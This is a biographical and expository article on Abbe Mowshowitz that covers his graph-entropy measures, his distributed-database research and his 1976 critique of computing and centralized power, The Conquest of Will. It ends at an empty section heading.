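# Abbe Mowshowitz: from graph theory to the social analysis of computing

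## Who is Abbe Mowshowitz, and where did he work?

Abbe Mowshowitz (born 1939) is an American computer scientist and professor emeritus at the City College of New York. In his first research, in the 1960s, he developed ways to measure the complexity of mathematical graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. Readers outside mathematics mostly know him for his 1976 book *The Conquest of Will*, which criticizes the effects of computers on power and judgment in large organizations. The two subjects are connected because defenders of centralized, computer-run administration often argued that a complex society requires it, and Mowshowitz had spent years studying the many different meanings of "complex".

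### Chicago and Michigan

Mowshowitz, a native of Liberty, New York, earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at the University of Chicago in 1961. His other three degrees are from the University of Michigan. The University of Amsterdam's *prof. dr. A. Mowshowitz, 1939*, an entry in its online register of professors, the Album Academicum, dates his master's in computer science to 1965, his master's in mathematics to 1966 and his doctorate in computer science to 1967. His faculty profile, the City College of New York's *Abbe Mowshowitz*, lists the same degrees without years.

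The dissertation, *Entropy and the Complexity of Graphs*, uses a measure from information theory to quantify a graph's structure. The entry *Abbe Mowshowitz* in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctorates and their supervisors, lists two advisers. Anatol Rapoport was a mathematical psychologist best known for his work on game theory and on when rivals cooperate. Manfred Kochen was an information scientist who studied how people organize and find knowledge, and how few acquaintances it takes to link two strangers. Both men applied mathematics to human behavior, which makes Mowshowitz's later change of subject seem a little less abrupt, though it is easy to read too much into that in hindsight.

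His four papers on graph complexity appeared in 1968 in the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics* and list his address as Michigan's Mental Health Research Institute. Despite its name, the institute included mathematicians and systems theorists as well as psychiatrists, and Rapoport also worked there. City College lists Michigan among Mowshowitz's earlier academic appointments but doesn't mention the institute, so the papers are better evidence of where in the university he worked.

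Mowshowitz studied at Chicago and Michigan, according to his department's profile, and both the Amsterdam register and the Mathematics Genealogy Project list his doctorate as Michigan, 1967. A page titled *Abbe Mowshowitz* on the ranking site AcademicInfluence instead lists a bachelor's, a master's and a doctorate, all from Columbia University. This is almost certainly wrong, and the site gives no dissertation, adviser or year.

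### Toronto, Vancouver, Cornell, Delft

His first post after Michigan was at the University of Toronto, where he worked in the computer science and industrial engineering departments in 1968–69. In 1969 he moved to the computer science department of the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. He held that post until 1980, and during that time he started teaching a course on computers and society and published *The Conquest of Will*.

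In January 1976, Computers and People (1976), a monthly that Edmund Berkeley edited from Newtonville, Massachusetts, ran an excerpt from the book under the title "Information, Power, and Complexity". Both the contents page and the first page of the article place Mowshowitz in the Department of Computer Science at Cornell University, in Ithaca, New York. This conflicts with the usual summaries of his career, which have him in Vancouver throughout the 1970s, apart from a visit to the Netherlands at the end of the decade. City College lists his earlier employers as Rensselaer, British Columbia, Toronto and Michigan, and omits Cornell.

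The magazine's byline placing Mowshowitz in the Cornell department is probably correct. Gerard Salton, who chaired the department, has a letter in the same issue, and the index to the 1975 volume lists two earlier contributions from him, so the editor would likely have heard about a mistake. Mowshowitz was probably there in the academic year 1975–76, because Berkeley's editorial discusses a police shooting from "early December or late November", and the issue must have gone to press after that. The most likely explanation is a visiting position or a sabbatical during his British Columbia appointment. The byline doesn't include his rank or length of stay, so it's reasonable to guess that he visited Cornell, but the evidence doesn't show that he taught there.

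Mowshowitz spent 1979–80 as a visiting professor at the Graduate School of Management in Delft, a forerunner of the Rotterdam School of Management. This was the first of several Dutch appointments, and it influenced his later work. In conversations there with Henk van Dongen and other colleagues, he developed the idea of virtual organization, a way of managing that separates a task's requirements from the means of meeting them.

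Mowshowitz's post at British Columbia ended in 1980, and his next known one began in 1982. The biographical summaries don't list a post for the two years between, so it is unclear who employed him then, if anyone. He did consult regularly from 1980 for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions until 1995.

From 1982 to 1984 he was director of research for the science and technology studies department at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in upstate New York. His known North American posts before then had been in computing or engineering, with the partial exception of the Michigan institute. In science and technology studies, historians, sociologists and philosophers examine how technical work is done and how it affects everyone else, so this job matched the subject of his book.

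### New York and the Dutch chairs

In 1984 Mowshowitz became professor of computer science at City College, and he also joined the doctoral faculty at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. He stayed for the rest of his career. The courses on his profile show that he divided his time between technical subjects (discrete mathematics and information retrieval) and management and ethics (a seminar in information systems management and part of the senior project).

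City College remained his home institution while he held his later positions in the Netherlands. The first was the Tinbergen chair at Erasmus University's Graduate School of Management in Rotterdam, which he held in 1990–91. It is named after Jan Tinbergen, the Dutch economist who shared the first Nobel prize in economics. City College says Mowshowitz received the chair partly in recognition of his work on computers and society.

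Mowshowitz next held a chair in Amsterdam in *sociaalwetenschappelijke informatica*, or social science informatics. Its full title adds "in particular the social aspects of informatics". *Informatica* is the ordinary Dutch word for computer science, but the chair belonged to the Faculty of Psychology. The department there worked on the human side of computing, which included building programs that imitate expert reasoning. SWI-Prolog, a widely used version of the programming language Prolog, takes its first three letters from the department's Dutch name. Judging by the chair's title, Mowshowitz's own subject was the effect of computers on society.

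Sources disagree about the dates of this appointment. The usual summaries give two stints, 1991–93 and 1994–97. The University of Amsterdam's register shows no gap, listing him as a visiting professor from September 1, 1991 to September 1, 1994, and then as a full professor until September 1, 1999. The register is the better authority on the formal appointments, since it gives exact days and records the change of rank. The shorter dates may still be right for the years when he was actually in Amsterdam, since he had a permanent job in New York and could easily have held the Amsterdam title for longer than he kept an office there.

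The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists three people who completed doctorates under Mowshowitz at Amsterdam: Peter van den Besselaar and Lambertus van Wegen in 1996, and D. Linda Garcia in 1997. Both years fall within his appointment there on either set of dates.

Van den Besselaar's path is the best documented, and he changed fields even more than his supervisor did. The University of Amsterdam's *prof. dr. P.A.A. van den Besselaar, 1953* lists a first-year examination in mechanical engineering at Eindhoven in 1971, an intermediate examination in mathematics at Utrecht in 1975, and a full degree in philosophy at Amsterdam in 1980. He received his doctorate in social science informatics on September 30, 1996, for a thesis called *Studies in social aspects of information technology*. From 2004 to 2011 he held an endowed chair in communication science at the same university, focusing on how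 the social sciences use information and communication technology. His inaugural lecture was on knowledge networks.

In Amsterdam, Mowshowitz also worked on the design and development of a computer network through which member states of the European Union could share information on drug-related issues. The project played some part in the creation of the European Monitoring Centre for Drugs and Drug Addiction, the agency in Lisbon that collects comparable figures on drug use from national offices across Europe. It was renamed the European Union Drugs Agency in 2024. The EU adopted the founding regulation in February 1993, while Mowshowitz was a visiting professor, so any influence on the decision to create the agency must date from his first year or two in Amsterdam. His later work could still have shaped how the agency exchanged data once it opened. It is unclear how large a part the project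 played in the agency's creation, or how much of his design survived in the network the centre went on to run.

He returned to Rotterdam for 2001–02, this time as CeTIM professor of technology innovation management at the Rotterdam School of Management. His book on virtual organization came out in 2002.

### Back to networks

Back in New York, Mowshowitz returned to graphs, this time as models of how real systems are connected. He did so through the International Technology Alliance, a research program funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence. He wrote his first paper for its annual conference in 2007 and fourteen more between 2009 and 2012. Akira Kawaguchi, a City College colleague, co-wrote four of those. Mowshowitz wrote more often with researchers working on the Gaian Database, a system that IBM developed in Britain.

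The group studied what it called a dynamic distributed federated database. Many machines each keep their own data, machines join as the system runs, and a user at any one of them can query all the others. A query travels from machine to machine, so the pattern of connections affects how long an answer takes and how much traffic it causes. If the network grows haphazardly, nobody knows much about that pattern in advance. Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi proposed steering the growth so that the connections form a graph whose properties mathematicians already understand.

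One such graph is the hypercube. In a hypercube of sixteen machines, each machine has a different label of four binary digits, and two machines are connected if their labels differ in exactly one digit. Each machine has four direct neighbors, and a message can get from any machine to any other in at most four steps by correcting one digit at a time. The hypercube needs 32 connections, while linking every pair directly would take 120. City College reports that the group used a hypercube to make query optimization more efficient, which means choosing a way to answer a question that uses few resources, and that they verified this on the Gaian Database. The verification covered only that one system, which the profile calls a special case.

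The profile also describes what the pair wanted to do next. One aim was to align the hypercube with the physical network. A hypercube specifies only which machines exchange messages, and those messages still have to cross physical links that may be arranged quite differently. Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi considered this problem hard enough in theory that they aimed for good approximate methods. They also wanted a sound definition of vulnerability to attacks that break a network into isolated pieces. For security, they hoped to use the known independent routes between machines in an engineered network for variations on network coding, a technique in which machines combine pieces of data before passing them on. In principle, this could replace encryption and use far less bandwidth. The profile reports no results for these proposals.

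Mowshowitz's military-funded papers on databases are unexpected from a critic of centralized power, but they fit the rest of his career. He had never quite stopped being a mathematician, and he had already practiced designing networks for administrators in the drug-information project.

City College now lists him as emeritus but gives no retirement date. He has kept publishing. In *Computers and Society in the Past Half Century*, Mowshowitz (2024) revisited *The Conquest of Will* nearly fifty years after it appeared.

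## What did his mathematics measure?

Three dots in a row, A, B and C, with a line from A to B and another from B to C, form a graph with three vertices (the dots) and two edges (the lines). If A and C trade places, every connection stays the same. Mathematicians call a rearrangement like this an automorphism. No automorphism can move B, because B has two neighbors and the others have one each. A and C therefore play the same role in the graph, and B plays a different one. Vertices that automorphisms can exchange form a set called an orbit, and this graph has two orbits, {A, C} and {B}.

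Mowshowitz's first measure of complexity depends only on the sizes of a graph's orbits. He turned those sizes into a single number using entropy, which Claude Shannon had introduced in 1948 to measure the information in messages. Entropy, measured in bits, describes how evenly a whole is divided among its parts. If all the items are in one part, the entropy is 0, because being told which part an item is in gives no information. Entropy is highest when every item is in a part of its own.

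### From molecules to orbits

The idea of applying entropy to graphs came from biology. Nicolas Rashevsky, a mathematical biologist at the University of Chicago, thought that an organism needs a great deal of information to find, break up and assimilate food, and that its molecules largely determine how much information it has. In *Life, information theory, and topology* (1955), he pointed out that a chemist's structural formula is basically a graph, in which physically identical carbon atoms can differ in position. In propane, for example, three carbons form a row, so the middle one has two carbon neighbors and the end ones have one each. Rashevsky proposed studying how such differences contribute to a molecule's information content.

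Ernesto Trucco (1956) took the next step in *A note on the information content of graphs*, using a graph's group, the full set of its automorphisms, to determine which vertices are equivalent. The main ingredients were therefore in print a decade before Mowshowitz's dissertation, and he credited both Rashevsky and Trucco. Li and Wei (2015), in *A survey of recent results in (generalized) graph entropies*, write that Rashevsky and Trucco introduced the entropy of a graph, and then that Mowshowitz "first defined and investigated" it. This gives Mowshowitz too much credit for the definition. He made the idea rigorous and worked out a theory of how the measure behaves.

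Mowshowitz (1968), in *Entropy and the Complexity of Graphs*, defined the structural information content of a graph as the entropy of its division into orbits. If a graph has n vertices, in orbits of sizes n1, n2 and so on up to nh, its structural information content is

I = −[(n1/n) log2(n1/n) + (n2/n) log2(n2/n) + … + (nh/n) log2(nh/n)].

The three-vertex path has orbits of sizes 2 and 1, so its score is −(2/3) log2(2/3) − (1/3) log2(1/3), or 0.918 bits. In a cycle of four vertices (a square), a rotation can carry any corner to any other, so there is only one orbit and the score is 0.

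At the other extreme are graphs whose only automorphism leaves every vertex in place. Apart from a single vertex, the smallest such graphs have six vertices. One example is a triangle with a tail of one edge on one corner, a tail of two edges on another, and nothing on the third. Each of its six vertices forms its own orbit, so it scores log2 6, or 2.585 bits, the maximum for a graph with six vertices.

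### The four papers

The four papers of 1968 share the dissertation's title, and the journal received the last of them in June 1967, the year of his doctorate. In the first, Mowshowitz found conditions under which the score of a product of two graphs equals the sum of their scores minus a correction. For example, a three-by-three grid is the product of two three-vertex paths. The paths' scores add up to 1.837 bits, but the grid scores 1.392 because flipping it across its diagonal exchanges the two paths, and this extra symmetry merges two orbits into one.

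In the second paper he extended the measure to directed graphs, whose edges are arrows, and proved that their orbits can have any combination of sizes. He did this by combining directed cycles, whose vertices are all alike, with directed paths, whose vertices are all different because the arrows distinguish the start from the end. For example, he built a 24-vertex graph with four orbits of one vertex, three of two, two of three and two of four.

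The second paper also covers infinite graphs. Mowshowitz approached an infinite graph through a growing sequence of finite ones and took the limit of their scores, but the result can depend on the sequence chosen. An infinite collection of separate squares scores 0 bits if every graph in the sequence consists of complete squares, and 0.918 bits if each also has one loose edge per square, to be completed into a square later. For another infinite graph, one sequence gives 0 and a different one gives infinity. He accepted that this dependence was in one sense a shortcoming, but he thought it might help in measuring the complexity of an algorithm, where it could be useful for the score to reflect how something is built.

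The third paper, subtitled "Graphs with Prescribed Information Content", is about graphs with a chosen score. In the fourth, he introduced a second measure and compared it with the first.

### A second measure, from coloring

A coloring of a graph gives each vertex a color so that no edge connects two vertices of the same color. Coloring a map so that neighboring countries differ is the same problem, with countries as the vertices and shared borders as the edges. The vertices of one color form a color class, and the sizes of the classes have an entropy, as the sizes of the orbits do.

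A graph has only one division into orbits, but it can have many colorings. In the fourth paper, Mowshowitz therefore considered only colorings that use the fewest possible colors, and defined the chromatic information content as the lowest entropy among them. For example, if a six-vertex graph needs at least three colors, and they can cover either 4, 1 and 1 vertices or 2, 2 and 2, the entropies are 1.252 and 1.585 bits, so the graph's chromatic information content is 1.252 bits.

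He restricted the measure to the fewest colors mainly for convenience, because mathematicians already knew a lot about that number. The restriction can change the result. In a graph of two connected hubs, each with ten other vertices attached only to it, two colors are enough, and they split the 22 vertices evenly, for an entropy of 1 bit. With a third color, all twenty outer vertices can share one color while each hub has its own, and the entropy drops to 0.53 bits. The chromatic information content is still 1 bit, because the measure excludes the three-color version.

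The two measures can give opposite results for the same graph. In the complete graph on four vertices, every vertex connects to every other. All four play the same role, so the structural information content is 0. But no two can share a color, so each vertex forms its own class, and the chromatic information content is log2 4, or 2 bits, the highest possible for four vertices.

| Graph | Orbit sizes | Structural (bits) | Color class sizes | Chromatic (bits) |
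|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path of three vertices | 2, 1 | 0.918 | 2, 1 | 0.918 |
| Cycle of four vertices | 4 | 0 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| Complete graph on four vertices | 4 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Triangle with tails of one and two edges | six of 1 | 2.585 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.459 |
| Tree with arms of one, two and three edges | seven of 1 | 2.807 | 4, 3 | 0.985 |

The tree in the last row shows what Mowshowitz considered the more serious kind of disagreement. A tree is a connected graph without cycles, and two colors are enough for any tree, so its chromatic score can never exceed 1 bit. But for every size from seven vertices up, some tree has no symmetry and therefore the maximum structural score. The measures agree on stars, such as the three-vertex path, in which one hub connects to all the other vertices.

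Mowshowitz saw this disagreement as a reason to study the two measures together. He wrote that the comparison prevents "outrageous claims" about how well a graph's information content reflects its complexity. Each measure captures one feature of a graph, which he described as a partial characterization.

### Körner's entropy

In 1973 the Hungarian information theorist János Körner introduced another quantity, now usually called graph entropy. It concerns codes for a source that produces letters at random with known probabilities, when some pairs of letters are indistinguishable. The tutorial *Graph entropy* presents this as a variant of Shannon's classic coding problem, in which all the letters are distinguishable. Körner's graph has the letters as vertices and an edge between any two that are distinguishable. Letters without an edge between them can share a codeword, so a code amounts to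 a coloring of the graph. Körner's entropy is the number of bits per letter that the best code needs for very long strings, if it may ignore a small fraction of improbable ones.

Körner's graph entropy differs from Mowshowitz's chromatic information content in two ways. Körner's probabilities are given separately from the graph, whereas Mowshowitz's are calculated from the sizes of the color classes. Körner's value is also a limit over longer and longer strings, which can need fewer bits per letter than letters encoded one at a time. A cycle of five vertices needs three colors, with classes of 2, 2 and 1, so its chromatic information content is 1.522 bits. If the vertices represent five equally likely letters, its Körner entropy is log2(5/2), or 1.322 bits.

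In *Source coding and graph entropies* (1996), Noga Alon and Alon Orlitsky related the number of bits a sender must transmit, for one message and for many, to what they called chromatic entropy and Körner entropy. Their chromatic entropy allows any number of colors, so it isn't quite Mowshowitz's measure either.

The chromatic measure appeared five years before Körner's and also uses colorings, which may be why it is sometimes credited with stimulating his work. In *Entropy and the Complexity of Graphs Revisited*, Mowshowitz and Dehmer (2012) explain that Körner developed his entropy to solve a coding problem. They mention no influence from the 1968 papers, though Mowshowitz had every reason to do so if he knew of any. Körner could still have read the papers, but the claim is probably wrong.

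### What symmetry misses

The main limitation of the structural measure is that it tracks only symmetry. Four separate dots, a square and the complete graph on four vertices all score 0, although they have zero, four and six edges. Any graph whose vertices are all alike scores 0, however large or intricate. Size can also make no difference to a nonzero score, since a thousand separate copies of the three-vertex path score 0.918 bits, the same as one copy.

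The measure also gives little information about large random graphs. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1963 that almost all large graphs have no symmetry, so a large graph picked at random almost certainly has the maximum score, log2 n, which depends only on the number of vertices, n. The measure is most informative for graphs that have some symmetry but not too much, as many molecules do. Mowshowitz and Dehmer recommend it for uses such as chemistry, where reactivity or the fit between structures matters, and the chromatic measure for problems about finding sets of unconnected elements.

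A more basic objection is that entropy may be the wrong tool for measuring complexity. In *Low Algorithmic Complexity Entropy-deceiving Graphs*, Zenil, Kiani and Tegnér (2017) argue that a graph has no entropy as such, only an entropy of whichever feature someone has chosen to look at. For example, a graph built from the binary digits of π has a table of connections that looks random and has very high entropy, but its vertices all have roughly the same number of neighbors, so the entropy of those numbers is low. Zenil and his colleagues prefer algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. The π graph has low algorithmic complexity because a short program can generate all of it.

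Zenil and colleagues also constructed a graph in which the nodes' numbers of neighbors are as varied as possible, with no number occurring more than three times. Judged by those numbers, the graph has maximal entropy and looks random, but a few lines of code can produce it.

Their examples use the entropy of connection tables and neighbor counts, and part of their criticism doesn't apply to Mowshowitz's measure. A graph's orbits don't depend on how it is described, so two complete descriptions of the same graph always give the same structural score. The rest of the criticism still applies. Vertices in the same orbit must have the same number of neighbors, so no orbit in the constructed graph can have more than three vertices. Its structural score is therefore within 1.585 bits of the maximum, even though the graph is simple to generate. Mowshowitz's own directed path is an even clearer case,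 because it has the maximum score for its size and can be generated just by drawing an arrow from each vertex to the next.

Mowshowitz had already made the objection that results depend on the chosen feature when he compared his two measures in 1968. His remark about infinite graphs also anticipated the idea that complexity might depend on how an object is built. He doesn't seem to have published a reply to Zenil and colleagues. Five years before their paper, he and Dehmer had classified Kolmogorov complexity as a separate, deterministic approach, alongside the probabilistic measures based on entropy. Entropy has the practical advantage of being computable. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every graph, so researchers have to approximate it. Zenil and colleagues concede that entropy takes much less computation, and they present their approach as a complement to it.

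### Return to the subject

Mowshowitz began publishing on graph entropy again in 2009, with a chapter written with Valia Mitsou for a book that Matthias Dehmer edited. The chapter's section *Entropy or the Information Content of Graphs* presents the orbit measure as an index of complexity relative to a graph's symmetry, which is a suitably modest description. Dehmer, who works on the mathematics of networks, became his main collaborator on graph entropy. Their joint papers started in 2010 and include the survey *A history of graph entropy measures* (Dehmer and Mowshowitz, 2011). They also worked on newer measures that give each vertex a weight, based for instance on how many other vertices lie at each distance from it, and take the entropy of the weights.

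Dehmer and Mowshowitz thought that many newcomers hadn't read the older work. In *A case study of cracks in the scientific enterprise* (2014), they accused researchers of poor scholarship and of reinventing existing measures in journal articles on network complexity. Some of those researchers wrote a rebuttal saying that Dehmer and Mowshowitz had themselves failed to cite the relevant literature. Russell Standish, an Australian complexity researcher, sided with Dehmer and Mowshowitz. In *Mechanical generation of networks with surplus complexity* (2014), he called the 1968 papers seminal and said that complex-systems researchers had largely forgotten them and then reinvented the work. He cited Dehmer and Mowshowitz's article for this, so his statement isn't independent evidence of the reinvention.

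During the same years, Mowshowitz wrote papers on distributed databases with Akira Kawaguchi and others. The City College of New York publication page lists fifteen of them, fourteen co-authored by Graham Bent, one of the Gaian Database researchers. The first was on the formal properties of networks of such databases. In 2009 he and Bent studied physical links in a mobile ad hoc network, in which devices connect directly and may move around. Two later papers were about combining tables of encrypted data.

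The hypercube that the group favored scores 0 on Mowshowitz's structural measure because every machine in it has an equivalent position. This regularity is useful to engineers because a method for routing messages that works from one machine works from all of them. The hypercube's chromatic score is 1 bit, since two colors split the machines evenly.

Researchers still cite the 1968 papers. In *Is star complexity a proxy for information based complexity of graphs?*, Standish (2025) compared his own measure with star complexity, the smallest number of operations needed to build a graph out of stars. He found almost no correlation between the two among graphs of 10 and 22 vertices with low star complexity, but a strong relationship between his measure and an easily computed upper bound on star complexity in a sample of 1,000 random graphs with 1,000 vertices each.

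Standish's measure is related to one that Mowshowitz introduced, but less closely than Standish implies by calling it "a specific instance" of that measure. Standish takes the length of a graph's description and subtracts the logarithm of the number of descriptions that give the same graph. On four labeled vertices, there are three ways to draw a square and twelve ways to draw a triangle with one extra vertex attached. Both graphs have four edges, and the square is 2 bits more complex by Standish's measure. By Mowshowitz's structural measure, the square is less complex, with 0 bits compared with 1.5 for the other graph.

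## How did he come to study the social effects of computing?

In 1973 Mowshowitz introduced an elective undergraduate course on computers and society at the University of British Columbia. That November, Anthony Dixon finished a doctorate under his supervision on finding cliques, groups of vertices that all connect to one another. According to the university's *CS Theses & Dissertations 1973*, Dixon compared five search methods, one of them his own. He also tried to shorten the search by treating similar vertices alike, an idea close to Mowshowitz's orbits.

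Three master's students followed in 1974. The University of British Columbia's *CS Theses 1974* lists Doug Humphreys's interactive graphics system for manipulating graphs and Lois Wright's information-theoretic measure of algorithmic complexity. Diane Bowman wrote about generating regular graphs, in which every vertex has the same number of neighbors (the list has "graphics", probably a slip). So Mowshowitz did not drop one subject for the other. But students take years over a thesis, so these four theses are better evidence of what he would supervise than of his own research at the time.

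In his 2024 introduction, Mowshowitz recalls that the book grew from his lecture notes for the course, and that he finished a first draft "almost exactly fifty years" earlier. That dates the draft to about 1974, within a year or so of the course's start. He wrote it on a mainframe's word processing system. Around then, a computer center director told him that word processing wasted resources better spent on differential equations.

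Computer science degrees were new, and Mowshowitz remembers students who were eager to learn about the social context of their field, though their enthusiasm faded during the 1970s as the technical curriculum grew. Their early interest helps explain why the course found an audience, but he doesn't say what drew him to the subject. Others were teaching it too. The 1975 index of Computers and People lists an article on a similar course at York University and two course outlines by Grace Hertlein, one for general education and one for computer science students.

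### The Conquest of Will

Mowshowitz published *The Conquest of Will: Information Processing in Human Affairs* with Addison-Wesley in 1976. Its fifteen chapters fall into four parts. He began with the history of technology and computing, then turned to management, work, education and health care. The third part, "Challenge: Control of Disorder", is about government, privacy, systems analysis and the idea of complexity. The fourth, "Identity and Uncertainty: The Machine as Mirror Image", covers machine intelligence and ends with a chapter on machines in literature.

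Mowshowitz chose the "of" in the title *The Conquest of Will* because it can mean both "by" and "over". He meant that people built computers to impose their will on a disorderly world, and that the same machines then encroach on people's own creative powers.

Mowshowitz accepted in principle the common 1970s view that the computer was a neutral tool, which could centralize or decentralize an organization depending on what its owners wanted. But he thought its main users were large hierarchical organizations, which used computers to extend the control they already had. He cited a 1967 study by Thomas Whisler, who found that companies with computers tended to eliminate middle managers or reduce their discretion. Mowshowitz also foresaw home terminals and electronic catalog shopping through "computer utilities", which would sell computing much as power companies sell electricity. He still expected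 their main social effect to be to concentrate information in the hands of officials.

In his chapter on complexity, Mowshowitz discusses the usual justification for central administration. Its defenders argued that society was becoming more complex and that only large organizations with computers could keep track of it, so centralization was unavoidable. Mowshowitz called this appeal to complexity the modern equivalent of the divine right of kings, because it presents an arrangement that benefits the powerful as part of the natural order.

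One of his objections was that "complex" has no single meaning, a point he had already made about graphs. In the part of the chapter that Computers and People printed in January 1976, he distinguished the complexity of a society's structure from the complexity that comes from individual choice. Caste made Indian society highly differentiated but left individuals little choice. Industrial countries have both kinds of complexity, and choice generates most of the checks, credit card records and changes of address that computers process. He thought administrators confused the two and so mistook a surplus of choices for a structure that needed central direction.

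Another objection was that people wrongly treat every complex question as a technical one. A civil engineer can design a bridge, and other experts can estimate its cost and traffic. But if a community can afford only one of a bridge, a school and a hospital, no kind of expert can tell it which to build.

He also thought the defenders had cause and effect backward. In the rest of the chapter, which Computers and People ran in February, he argued that central power weakens families and local communities. The resulting disorder seems to require more administrators and police, whose power weakens communities further. He used "the myth of complexity" to mean the belief that nobody can change the conditions that make more central power seem necessary.

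He relied on the French political theorist Bertrand de Jouvenel for the history. Around 1200, the king of France lived off his own estates, collected no regular taxes and had a small bodyguard. Louis XIV had an army of 200,000. The Revolution brought in conscription, though one might have expected it to reverse the trend. Under Napoleon, the state's budget doubled.

Jouvenel's history is good evidence that central power grew under very different governments, long before computers. It is weaker evidence that this growth caused the disorder, and it doesn't show how much computers added. Mowshowitz's alternative was to break large institutions into smaller, self-governing ones, accepting less choice in exchange for more stability. He considered the loss of choice small, but many people who had left a village or an extended family would have disagreed. Caste is also an awkward example for someone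 who hoped that shared values could replace coercion, since it has depended on a good deal of coercion.

### How a policy becomes a record

Mowshowitz set out the argument most clearly in a public lecture at the State University of New York at New Paltz in March 1977. In the published text, *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment* (1977), he wrote that computers "are instruments, but they are not neutral". He traced their use in management back to the factory.

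Factory owners had divided a craftsman's work into simple steps that machines or less skilled workers could perform. Mowshowitz saw large organizations doing the same to decisions, and replacing middle managers as factories had replaced craftsmen. They first break a complicated decision into simpler elements, then replace the experienced decision-maker with a combination of people and machines directed by senior managers, and finally have a program do the whole job. He called the drive behind this process bureaucratic rationalism. He thought it would continue with or without breakthroughs in artificial intelligence, just as mechanized production had not depended on any one branch of engineering.

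Management theorists likened good decision-making to a scientific investigation. The manager notices a problem, works out the likely results of different actions, and picks the best. Mowshowitz objected that a scientist is supposed to seek the truth, whereas a manager pursues the organization's goals. The theory takes those goals as given. Once people accept it, they discuss only which method is most efficient, and asking whether the goal is good starts to sound unscientific.

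Welfare was his main example. The policy question is whether a welfare program should help people become independent or just maintain them at a basic level. These programs are expensive, so administrators look for savings, and they look for them in better records because computers are good at tracking transactions. "Reform" comes to mean catching fraud and standardizing reports. Caseworkers have to describe each client in a form the machine can process, which makes it possible to give them more clients and less time with each. Mowshowitz predicted that the caseworker would become a "data gathering policeman", if the job survived at all.

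By then the organization has in effect answered the policy question, even if nobody chose that outcome, because a system like this is suited to maintaining people rather than rehabilitating them. The system is also hard to remove because it cost a lot to build and its administrators have strong reasons to ask for a bigger one.

Mowshowitz conceded that computers might reduce paperwork and help some clients get benefits they were entitled to. He also admitted that the effects on social workers could "only be surmised", and said that hard data would come too late to be of much use, so his argument about welfare is a forecast. His best evidence was Ida Hoos's study of a failed attempt to apply systems analysis to welfare in California in the 1960s. The analysts knew little about welfare and modeled what their computers could handle.

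He similarly forecast that hospitals would turn doctors into managers of less qualified staff and diagnostic computers, and would use any time saved to treat more patients rather than to spend longer with each one. He expected the same of schools and welfare offices, and concluded that better design could not make such systems humane as long as productivity was their purpose.

The lecture also discusses responsibility in hierarchies, which concentrate power at the top but divide the technical work among many people, none of whom can easily connect their own task to its effect on society. Mowshowitz suggested that this might explain an attitude that Donn Parker, a researcher at the Stanford Research Institute, often found among computer criminals, who said they had hurt no one but the corporation.

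Some of his other evidence is poor. He said that a Ford cost about a third of an assembly-line worker's annual wages in the 1920s and still did fifty years later, and that the newer cars were not appreciably better in function, durability or reliability. He concluded from this that larger-scale production had brought almost no gain in efficiency. But a Ford of 1977 was much faster and more comfortable than a Model T and needed far less maintenance.

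### Herbert Simon's case for hierarchy

Mowshowitz argued most often against Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. In a 1962 article, "The Architecture of Complexity", Simon observed that a large share of the complex systems in nature are hierarchies. For example, cells form tissues, and tissues form organs.

Simon explained this with a story about two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One has to finish a watch in a single sitting, because it falls apart if he puts it down. The other builds stable units of about ten parts and then combines them, so he loses little work when interrupted. Simon argued that evolution favors the second method. If so, companies and governments have departments within divisions for a reason, and replacing hierarchy with something else would probably fail.

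Mowshowitz replied that a liver cell has no views for the brain to consider, but a corporate employee can judge whether the organization's goals are worth pursuing, and does not need expert credentials to do so. He added that efficient production may be the wrong goal for some institutions, and that people could change modern hierarchies, because particular historical conditions had produced them.

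This is a good reply to anyone who uses biology to defend the power of senior managers. It is less clear that Simon did so in the 1962 article, where "hierarchy" mainly means units within units, whether or not any unit gives orders. Mowshowitz acknowledged in the book that Simon's definition did not require domination, but in the lecture he left this out and treated Simon's argument as a case for centralized control. The watchmaker story could even support Mowshowitz. Its lesson is that small units should be able to hold together on their own, which is roughly what he wanted for communities.

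### Was it the first?

In 2024 Mowshowitz called his book "arguably the first critical-analytic study of computers and society". The obvious rival is *Social Issues in Computing*, which the Toronto computer scientists Kelly Gotlieb and Allan Borodin published in 1973. Borodin proposed a course on computers and society when he joined the University of Toronto in the fall of 1969, according to Hewitt's (2023) interview with him, *Reflecting on 'Social Issues in Computing,' 50 years later*. Mowshowitz had worked in the same department until that year. Borodin and Gotlieb taught the course together and turned their notes into a book, as Mowshowitz later did in Vancouver.

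Gotlieb and Borodin's book came out three years before Mowshowitz's and covers many of the same topics, including privacy, employment, shifts in power and the political process. The books differ mostly in attitude. Gotlieb and Borodin acknowledged the dangers but believed that computers "have already contributed and will continue to contribute positively" to solving social problems. Mowshowitz distrusted the institutions that would be solving them, and he gave much more space to history.

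*The Conquest of Will* was therefore not the first book on computers and society, or the first textbook. His claim is easier to defend because it includes the word "critical", but there were earlier critical works too. Robert Boguslaw had criticized the designers of computer systems in *The New Utopians* (1965), and the reference list of the 1977 lecture includes Kenneth Laudon's *Computers and Bureaucratic Reform* (1974). Mowshowitz has a stronger case for the much narrower claim that he wrote the first broad critical history of the subject.

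Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in the same year. According to Just Tech's summary of the same title, he argued that computers can decide by calculation but should never make important choices, because they will always lack compassion and wisdom. Mowshowitz worried more that organizations could mechanize judgment while people were still doing the work. He had criticized a 1969 article by Weizenbaum for ignoring the long history of centralization.

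*Book review* (1976), in a newsletter of the engineering society IEEE, called the book "profound and learned" and noted that Mowshowitz drew on everyone from systems analysts to social philosophers. The book also reached readers outside computing through Martin Green's review in Worldview, a magazine of ethics and international affairs, which is listed in the contents of *Volume 19, no. 12, December 1976* (1976). A colleague told Mowshowitz, less solemnly, "your theology is showing".

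### Fiction, bias and committees

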